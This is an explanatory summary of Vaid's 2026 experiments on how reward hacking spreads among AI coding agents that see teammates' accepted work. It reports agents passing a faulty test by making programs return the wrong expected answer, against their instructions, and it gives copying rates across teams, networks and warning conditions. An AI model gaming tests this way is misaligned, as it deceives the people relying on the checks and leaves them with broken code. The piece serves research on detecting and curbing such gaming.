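In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how far agents with no friends or reputation influence their teammates, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automatic check. The agents had to write programs, but one test for each program was faulty, so every correct program failed it. An agent could cheat by making its program give the wrong answer that the faulty test expected. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task.

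Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, which marked each program as accepted or rejected. Among agents who had seen a cheating program that had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. However, every agent in these networks followed the rules on a second problem.

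The agents copied the same cheat more often when the record marked it as accepted, so they may have treated acceptance as permission. They may also have copied it because it was the only solution they had seen pass the test. Good researchers also copy honest solutions they have seen work. Either explanation could hold even if the agents didn't want their teammates' approval.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. This may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

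A team may need only a few members who object to cheating. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat when nobody objected. That fell to 12 after a warning from one honest agent, and to 2 after warnings from two. But warnings were much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted. In another experiment, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning in that case, compared with 20 per cent when the record didn't label the cheat.

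Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates could be very different in scientific work. Vaid recommends that systems accept a program only after it passes hidden tests. That should keep many cheats out of the record, but it wouldn't stop agents from all adopting the first honest method that seemed to work, which is how Zollman's scientists went wrong.
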